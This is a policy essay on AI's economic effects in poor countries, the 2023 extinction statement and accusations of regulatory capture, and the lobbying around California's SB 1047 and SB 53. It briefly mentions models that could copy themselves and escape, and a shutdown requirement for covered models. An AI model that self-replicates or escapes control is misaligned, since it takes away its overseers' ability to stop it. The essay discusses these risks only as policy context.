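In the past, factories automated after wages had risen and many workers had enough education to move into services. *AI could keep poor countries poor* argues that factories in Bangladesh are automating before the country has reached that level of wages and education. Some African countries hoped to skip factories and go straight to selling digital services, in which remote workers can earn two to four times a factory wage, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*. If AI takes over those services, these countries will be unable to rely on either factories or digital services to develop.

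Others think AI could be worth most in poor countries because experts are scarce there. In a rich country, an AI system that can diagnose a rash may save a patient a week's wait for a dermatologist. If the nearest dermatologist is more than a day's travel away, it may provide the only diagnosis the patient will get. Fan and Nguyen's method would value both diagnoses at a local professional's wage for the time saved, which could badly understate the benefit to the second patient.

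danbjork, in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, takes this argument further. In rich countries, people who worry about jobs want AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. But where there are few knowledge workers to replace, full automation could help people with less education, who could ask AI for a complete marketing strategy instead of help with a spreadsheet. Even so, danbjork expects such systems to need experts to oversee them, and the poorest countries may not have enough. An AI adviser may also make more mistakes in languages and on local matters that were rare in its training data, and a patient with no access to a doctor is poorly placed to notice.

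The argument about scarce experts is convincing when applied to people who use AI, but it doesn't resolve Korinek and Stiglitz's concern about exports. A call-centre agent who has lost a job will still need an income, even with better medical advice. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore propose reforms to the rules of the world economy so that developing countries receive more of the benefits of AI.

### Where the money goes

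When a company in Kenya pays $100 for a foreign AI service, most of the profit in that payment goes to the AI company, its suppliers and their shareholders, few of whom are Kenyan. Kenya can charge sales tax on the service, but other countries usually tax most of the profit. The purchase can still be good for Kenya. If the service saves the company $300, the $200 left after paying for it stays with the company, its workers or its customers. But Kenya would be much worse off if a foreign client used the same service to replace the Kenyan company.

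For now, investors, mostly in rich countries, also cover the cost of free AI assistants in poor countries, where many people could not afford a subscription. At $20 a month, a subscription costs $240 a year, almost a quarter of the average income in a country where people earn an average of $1,000 a year.

Open-weight models help mainly by making AI cheaper. If the Kenyan company switched to one and got the 90% discount that Demirer and colleagues estimate, its bill would fall from $100 to $10. It would keep another $90, even if the $10 went to a data centre abroad. A Kenyan firm could also download a model, adapt it to Swahili and keep the profit from selling the service. It would still need imported chips, reliable electricity and skilled engineers, but the model's developer could not later raise the price or take the model away.

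Cheap models don't protect exports, though. The American company in the example could use an open-weight model too, and if that cut its cost per question from 50 cents to 5, the call centre in Manila would find it even harder to compete.

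## The 2023 statement on extinction and what followed it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The accusation that such warnings serve the companies came the same day, when the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

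### Who signed

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists 50 prominent signatories. Twenty of them worked for companies that develop AI, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Inflection AI and Stability AI. Another 22 held posts at universities or research institutes. The other eight included a US congressman, a former UN official and Bill Gates.

People without an obvious stake signed the same statement as the company heads. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Andrew Barto, who each co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist behind the best-known estimate of what AI users gain, also signed. Some other signatories, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock, have no evident interest in AI's success but also no special knowledge of its dangers, so their signatures are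 weaker evidence.

A university post doesn't rule out a financial interest. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the two most cited computer scientists, signed the statement as an emeritus professor but had worked at Google until the month it was published. He said he left to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google. Hinton was 75, so he probably gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have.

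Signing also committed people to very little. The statement proposes no rule, and someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%. The list of signatories therefore shows that concern reached well beyond the companies, but not what any of them would accept to reduce the risk.

### What Altman asked for in Washington and Brussels

Two weeks before the statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was a little less definite and suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements".

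Altman preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do. Examples included the ability to manipulate people or help create new biological agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

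This proposal is the best evidence from 2023 for the barrier claim, even though it would have exempted small companies at first. Suppose only three companies can build a model that helps design a pathogen. When a licensing law passes, it burdens only those three. But the cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls quickly, and a few years later a start-up might be able to build such a model too. It would then need a licence from an agency that the three large companies had dealt with for years, and it might never get permission to release the model's parameters for anyone to download. The start-up's model would be just as able to help design a pathogen, though, so the barrier could be worth having whatever Altman's motive was.

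Altman didn't use extinction to argue for the licence. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quotes Altman's earlier description of superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then asks about his biggest nightmare. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, objected that this was surely not Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Later he proposed safeguards against models that could copy themselves and escape, according to SecurityWeek. Someone using extinction to sell licensing would probably have discussed it when Blumenthal brought it up.

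OpenAI took a different position in Europe. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published documents about OpenAI's dealings with European officials over the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act places strict requirements, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. It also opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose output people might mistake for human work, and asked for exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

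OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and put a shorter list of duties on the makers of powerful models. Microsoft and Google also lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on businesses that put AI to a high-risk use. That would have shifted costs onto many firms smaller than the model makers, as the barrier claim predicts. But OpenAI based its case on its existing safety measures and the usefulness of its products, and didn't need to invoke extinction.

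Altman's positions in Washington and Brussels are compatible. He wanted rules for powerful future models and light treatment for the models OpenAI was already selling. In November 2023 he said current models were fine and heavy regulation was probably unnecessary for the next couple of generations. This is convenient for OpenAI, since the costs of regulation would come later, but someone who sincerely thought the danger lay in future models would say the same. Altman testified to the Senate again two years after his first appearance. Fortune (2025) describes this testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 call for licensing, though the later hearing had a different focus.

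### Andreessen, Ng and AlgorithmWatch

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the most sweeping accusation in June 2023, in an essay for his firm, a16z. He used Yandle's image of sincere Baptists and profiteering bootleggers to argue that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example was American banking reform after 2008, when campaigners wanted to restrain banks that were "too big to fail". He said the big banks took over the reform and were much larger by the time he wrote.

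Andreessen stretches Yandle's idea when he says that people who receive a salary or grants to raise fears about AI are probably bootleggers. Yandle's bootleggers profit from the rule itself, but a salaried safety researcher earns nothing extra if a licensing law shuts out a start-up. Baptist ministers draw salaries too, and that doesn't make them bootleggers. The label does fit an AI company that wants a licence its rivals can't get. Andreessen explains those companies' warnings differently. He says that people who build AI confess to its dangers to claim credit for its importance, which is close to the sales claim.

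Andreessen says exposing motives isn't enough, and he also argues against the risk itself. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is mathematics and code and has no goals. His firm invests in AI companies and would lose money if regulation slowed them, so by his standard readers should discount his reassurance as well.

Andrew Ng's accusation was narrower. Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and taught Altman at Stanford. In October 2023 he told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Business Insider quotes him as calling this fear a weapon for lobbyists. Its report on the quarrel that followed noted that Ng had not named any company. David Sacks later made a similar accusation against Anthropic.

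At a World Economic Forum (2023) meeting, Ng said his biggest surprise of the year was how much time he had spent persuading governments not to outlaw open-source software or make it impractical. In his letter *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm*, he grants that many worried people are sincere, but lists others who gain from fear, such as speakers who earn fees, non-profits that raise money and legislators who attract donations. Ng has interests too, since he runs an AI education company and an investment fund, and businesses of that kind benefit from cheap open models.

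The list of signatories fits Ng's accusation only partly. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and both companies sell access to closed models and could gain from limits on open ones. No leader from Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight language models, signed. But Emad Mostaque did, and his company, Stability AI, was best known for an image model that anyone could download.

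AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, offers a third version, which combines the distraction claim with a claim about lobbying. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by casting doubt on evidence of harm. He argues that AI companies instead talk about future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He points out that some executives signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, then continued development anyway.

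Kayser-Bril's main evidence that the strategy worked is a September 2023 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She repeated the wording of the May statement and, moments later, praised voluntary rules for AI companies in the United States. He adds that she pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months after the speech.

The law itself counts against Kayser-Bril's argument, though the sequence of events is suggestive. The Commission's original 2021 proposal placed no special duties on makers of general-purpose models. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024, after a year of talk about extinction, requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents. These duties fall on the companies he accuses. The Commission's main proposal to loosen the Act came only in November 2025, and by then there was another explanation for loosening it,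 the fear that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

Kayser-Bril also attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center said it was crucial to address the harms AI was already causing.

### What other technology executives said

If warnings of extinction sell AI, we would expect the companies with the most AI to sell to give them. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, collected technology executives' statements on the subject, and the table gives a selection.

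| Executive | Date | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2016 | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | 2018 | The idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2023 | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | February 2023 | Runaway AI, if it happens, is "a real problem" |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | April 2023 | The downside is that humanity at some point loses control of its technology |
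| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | June 2023 | He is "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with human-level abilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | The chance of a catastrophe for civilisation may be 10% to 25% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | November 2023 | He doesn't think that everyone will go extinct |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2023 | AI is no different from how microwaves work |
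| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | November 2024 | Slowing down is the last thing we want to do |

The heads of the largest companies mostly dismissed the danger or played it down, and it didn't hurt them. In November 2023, when Nadella and Pichai were speaking enthusiastically about AI, Fortune (2023) reported that shares in Microsoft and Google's parent company had each risen by more than 50% that year, adding $1.6 trillion to their shareholders' wealth. Huang's company, Nvidia, gained even more from the boom. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang was still dismissing such fears as science fiction in 2026.

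Altman and Amodei also became more optimistic as their companies grew. In late 2024 Amodei published a long essay on how well things could go, and Altman published a similarly optimistic blog post that didn't mention extinction. If the warnings were a sales tactic, they should have grown stronger, because both companies were raising far more money by then than when their leaders warned most bluntly.

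A narrower version of the sales claim could still be true. Talk of enormous danger might help a start-up that has no product and needs attention, then become a liability once it has customers and regulators to worry about. Altman's record fits this quite well. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Elon Musk, who shared that fear, became one of OpenAI's main early donors. But Altman's record also fits a sincere founder who came under pressure from investors, or one who changed his mind as AI developed. Quotations alone can't show which explanation is right.

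Lovely's collection isn't a representative sample either, because he chose the executives and the quotations. He did include remarks that count against his case, such as Nadella's and Pichai's concerns about losing control. The collection ends in December 2024, so it doesn't cover the calls for pacing in 2026.

The evidence supports the barrier claim slightly better than the sales claim. Microsoft and Google could easily afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small rival, yet their chief executives did little to spread the fear that might have produced such rules. Meta's dismissals fit the barrier claim, since it had open-weight models to protect. But Zuckerberg called the fear hysterical in 2016, seven years before Meta released its first Llama model, so protecting those models can't have been his original reason.

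### Testing the distraction claim on the public

*Nature*'s editors made the distraction claim in a June 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

The best experimental evidence on this question comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

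Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

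If the distraction claim is right, people who read about extinction should worry less about immediate harms than the control group does. The table shows the difference between the two groups' average ratings.

| What participants rated | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
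| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more concerned about existential harm. Concern about immediate harm also rose on most measures, though usually by too little to rule out chance. The only fall in the table, 0.42 points in the second study, deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would look significant by chance alone. After they adjusted for this, the fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05).

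The third study was partly an attempt to repeat this result, but the fall did not recur. A simple average of the two studies gives a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could well be chance. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

These experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. However, they measured reactions straight after reading, and years of such headlines could have a different effect. Participants could also express high concern about both kinds of harm, while a legislature, newspaper or charity has to divide limited time and money between them. The experiments don't show whether talk of extinction has changed what lawmakers take up or which research gets funded.

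Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all on present harms. If it gives four of them to extinction, only six remain for present harms, even if every member cares about those harms as much as before. But if alarm about extinction leads the committee to hold 16 hearings, it can spend six on extinction and still hold ten on present harms. Surveys of the public can't show which of these happened.

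The Senate hearing at which Altman testified looks more like the second case. Senators asked about elections, local news, copyright and liability for harm caused by AI, and Blumenthal turned even Altman's remark about humanity's existence into a question about jobs. But this was only one hearing, held two weeks before the statement came out. The House of Lords later warned that fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The warning shows that legislators saw a risk of distraction, but it isn't evidence that they had been distracted.

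### The distraction argument step by step

The most careful analysis of the claim is by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They restate it as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while arguing for self-regulation.
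- It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus on possible future developments when they propose laws.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

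Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. They accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but executives were also prominent in arguments over tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down.

They find little sign of the third effect. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in 2024, Pichai called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. According to whistleblowers, OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks, which it would have little reason to do if talk of danger helped the company. California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks. President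 Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they allow there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might reduce present harms without reducing the risk of extinction.

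One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. His affiliation is a reason to check the argument, which anyone can do.

Their request for evidence of causation is fair. Anyone who says that one topic distracts from another is claiming that it causes a loss of attention, and should support that claim. Otherwise, people could blame any topic that became popular in 2023 for whatever lawmakers failed to do.

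But they ask too much of the critics in two ways. First, their version of the argument requires all four effects, so refuting any one would defeat it, although a critic needs to show only one. If talk of extinction had taken over lawmakers' agendas, it would be a distraction even if it had attracted no investment.

Second, they hold the critics' evidence to a higher standard than their own. They cite a finding that interest in AI ethics, and funding for it, held steady or grew while talk of existential risk spread. That doesn't rule out distraction. If grants for research on present harms rose from $10 million to $12 million a year, but would have reached $15 million without the talk of extinction, then that talk cost the research $3 million a year. The governor's veto is weak evidence too, because the distraction claim is partly about lawmakers' time, and California's legislators had already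 spent months on the bill. They also suggest that concern about extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now, but that is itself a causal claim, and their evidence for it is only suggestive.

A more reasonable standard would be to compare legislatures or charitable foundations that took up extinction in 2023 with similar ones that didn't, and see what each went on to do about present harms. A critic could also point to a specific loss, such as a cancelled hearing or a redirected grant. Critics might first cite Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, because it emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international summits naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave out local air pollution. To count the summit as a distraction, critics would have to show that the British government would otherwise have spent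 the effort on present harms rather than on some other subject.

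## California's two AI safety bills and who lobbied on each side

A company may risk much more by taking a position on a bill than by signing a statement about extinction. In 2024 and 2025 California's legislature passed two bills on catastrophic risks from AI, and companies, investors and researchers wrote letters for and against them. If the barrier claim is right, the leading developers should have supported these bills and smaller rivals should have opposed them.

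The leaders' positions matter more to this test than those of small companies. Small companies would oppose a law that kept them out of the market, but they would also oppose it if they disliked regulation in general. A leader might support a law to keep out competitors, or because it sincerely feared its own technology. Opposition from the leaders is hard to reconcile with the barrier claim.

### What SB 1047 required

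State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It also applied to companies that fine-tuned (further trained) such a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million.

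From 2027 a state agency could have changed the thresholds for operations, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation. This would have protected latecomers, because computing gets cheaper. Suppose training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs $120 million in one year and $60 million two years later. The first company to train one would have had to comply, but a start-up that trained an identical model two years later would not. The licence that Altman proposed to the US Senate in 2023 could have had the opposite effect, since he preferred a threshold based on what a model can do.

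Before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

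### Positions on SB 1047

Many people expected the bill to benefit the largest companies. Fortune (2024) described a worry that regulation would favour a few developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and reported that Altman's call for regulation had made many people suspicious.

But OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, telling Wiener on 21 August 2024 that Congress should regulate frontier models because weapons risks are a matter of national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It didn't suggest any amendment that would win its support. It said it supported three bills in Congress, which covered a federal AI safety institute, researchers' access to AI resources, and AI education. As OpenAI described them, none put safety duties on developers.

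OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 did not flatly contradict Altman, because he had asked for a federal agency that could license powerful models and SB 1047 was a state bill. But the bill was also milder than his proposal. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill, noted that it had no licensing regime and called it the "bare minimum". If OpenAI wanted safety rules as a barrier to competitors, it still opposed the ones in this bill.

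OpenAI's letter also fits poorly with the claim that AI companies warn of catastrophe to distract lawmakers from present harms. In it, OpenAI proposed that states work on present harms such as biased hiring software and deepfakes, and leave catastrophic risks to the federal government.

Anthropic was more favourable to the bill. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It had earlier offered support only if legislators amended the bill. They then made many of the changes it wanted, removing a proposed new regulator and narrowing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had therefore used its influence to make the bill less strict, which would also have made it a lower barrier to entry.

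One provision might have given Anthropic an advantage. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its safety plan compared with those of developers of comparable models. Anthropic already had a detailed plan, which would have helped set the standard for everyone else. But the companies with comparable models were mostly giants such as Google and Meta.

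Google and Meta both objected to the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a legislative analysis that listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. The article adds that no Big Tech company publicly supported the bill. According to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* (2024), Google said the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and Meta said it would discourage the release of open models such as its Llama.

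Elon Musk was an exception, writing in late August that California should probably pass the bill. His company xAI was then behind OpenAI and might have gained from anything that slowed the leaders, but the bill would have covered xAI's largest models too. Musk had also been warning about AI for a decade.

Investors in start-ups opposed the bill most fiercely. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm also known as a16z, had stakes in nearly 100 companies developing AI and argued that the bill would handicap entrepreneurs and benefit the largest technology companies. In an interview on its website, a16z called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, signed a letter with more than 130 founders warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener called this false because the criminal penalty was for lying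 to the state. The final bill dropped the penalty of perjury.

Academics were divided. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose new start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it. Ion Stoica of Berkeley, who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese open models later took the lead, although the bill never became law.

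### Small companies and open-weight models

The simplest objection was that large companies can afford compliance more easily. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that they have "armies of lawyers", while a start-up must hire expensive outside ones. Suppose compliance costs $5 million for each covered model. That would add 0.5% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion on computing, and 5% to those of one that spends $100 million. But a start-up that spends $10 million training a model would pay nothing, because its model would not be covered.

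Andreessen Horowitz replied that the threshold would soon cover start-ups, many of which had already raised well over $100 million. But the threshold applied to the cost of computing for a single model, not to the money a company had raised. The firm listed only three existing models above even the lower threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and they belonged to Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its complaint that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost was fair at the time, but legislators then added the $10 million minimum.

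The objection about open-weight models was much stronger. The bill required developers to assess the risks of later modifications, such as someone removing a model's safeguards. Makers of open-weight models can't prevent such modifications. If someone used a modified copy in an attack, the original developer might have to convince a court that publishing the original model had been reasonable.

The bill didn't require these developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control, and it didn't count harm from information that was already public. Still, a cautious lawyer might have advised Meta to stop publishing its best models. A coalition letter on the website of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the bill as gradually phasing out open-source AI near the frontier.

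Small companies would then have suffered even though the bill didn't regulate them. At the price gap that Demirer and colleagues estimate, a start-up that paid $10,000 a month to run an open model might have to pay $100,000 for a closed one if open models fell too far behind. Makers of closed models would gain, as the barrier claim predicts. Yet of the three best known, OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, and only Anthropic leaned in favour.

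Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Start-ups had made the opposite complaint, that the bill would apply to them.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

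After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Li and two others to recommend a better approach. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on the group's June 2025 report. The bill passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 8 and became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations |
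| Who has the full duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
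| Maximum fine for a developer | 10% of the cost of training computing, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow that plan, and publish the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The law doesn't set a standard for how safe the model must be. Frontier developers of any size must report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but a smaller developer's public report needs only basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

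Legislators weakened the bill further as it advanced. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they made these changes to address opponents' concerns:

- They removed outside audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They stopped protecting contractors who report dangers.
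- They let companies keep assessments of models used only internally out of public view.

A $1 million fine is trivial for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, or $1 million roughly every 12 minutes. Bad publicity and the legal duty to tell the truth may influence such a company more than the fine does.

### How the positions compare with the prediction

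The table uses the committee's September 2025 list of supporters and opponents for most of the positions on SB 53.

| Party | SB 1047 | SB 53 | What the barrier claim predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Not listed; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments | Support |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Not listed | Support |
| Meta | Had concerns | Not listed | Unclear, because it is large but published open-weight models |
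| Anthropic | Leaned in favour after amendments | Supported | Support |
| Elon Musk | Supported | Not listed | Unclear, because xAI was a large newcomer |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Not listed | Opposition |
| Start-ups | Y Combinator and over 130 founders opposed | A few supported, including Elicit | Opposition |
| Academics | Divided | Some research centres supported | No prediction |

Of the leading developers, only Anthropic clearly behaved as the barrier claim predicts. Start-ups opposed SB 1047, as predicted, but so did some of the richest companies in the world. A general dislike of regulation explains this pattern better than a plan by the leaders to shut out small rivals.

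A company missing from the list might still have lobbied through a trade group. Three such groups opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which has Google and Meta as members. The groups objected that the bill focused on large developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build risky models too.

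The groups' proposal would have extended the law's full duties to small developers, a change in the direction the barrier claim predicts. But they opposed the bill and may not have expected it to be broadened. They also had a reasonable argument, since Newsom's experts had warned against using a developer's size to decide whom to regulate. Anthropic took the opposite view and said that smaller companies should not bear unnecessary burdens.

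Anthropic's support still served its interests, because the law could make rivals take on costs that Anthropic already bore. Anthropic said in its letter, which the committee reproduces, that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If Anthropic spent $20 million a year on safety reports and a rival spent nothing, a law that made both publish such reports would remove the rival's $20 million advantage. Anthropic made this argument openly, warning that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. It was referring to other frontier companies, and those with revenue below $500 million would have only the lighter duties.

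The timing also suggests that Anthropic preferred a weak law to a strong one. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, a few days after the last amendments raised the threshold and cut the fine. This is some evidence of self-interest, but a company that wanted to burden its rivals should have preferred the earlier version.

### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy work, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He described advanced AI as a mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine, and said he was afraid of where it might lead.

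David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He also said Anthropic preferred a national standard to separate state laws.

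The point about customers is only partly convincing. Start-ups that build products on Claude, such as a legal assistant, are customers, but Anthropic could gain if start-ups that train their own frontier models disappeared, because those are competitors. The revenue threshold is a better answer, though Amodei overstated it slightly, since smaller frontier developers still have some light duties. Very few start-ups train models large enough for these duties to apply.

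Sacks also gave Anthropic too much credit for the regulation. Three advocacy groups officially sponsored SB 53, and its dozens of supporters included labour unions, children's advocates and the University of California. Anthropic endorsed the bill only days before it passed. The endorsement may still have helped, because legislators could point to a frontier company that thought the rules were workable.

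Sacks had a stronger argument about the number of state laws. Even an easy rule can become expensive if every state has its own version. If each of 50 states required a separate annual report that cost $200,000 to prepare, a company would spend $10 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much in about two hours, but the cost could ruin a start-up. But this argument applies only to laws that cover start-ups, and SB 53 mostly doesn't.

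### How AI companies influence policy

Researchers who study regulatory capture in AI worry more about weak rules than strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals and neglected others. The last concern is close to the distraction claim.

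Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned influence through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems governments take up and how they think about them. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Nine mentioned managing information, as when a company decides what regulators can learn about its models. These counts don't measure how effective each channel is.

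In California, advocacy is the easiest form of influence to see, because companies and trade groups asked for specific changes and legislators made many of them. Agenda-setting is harder to measure. Frontier companies had helped make catastrophic risk a prominent subject, but most of them tried to stop or soften the bill that legislators wrote about it.

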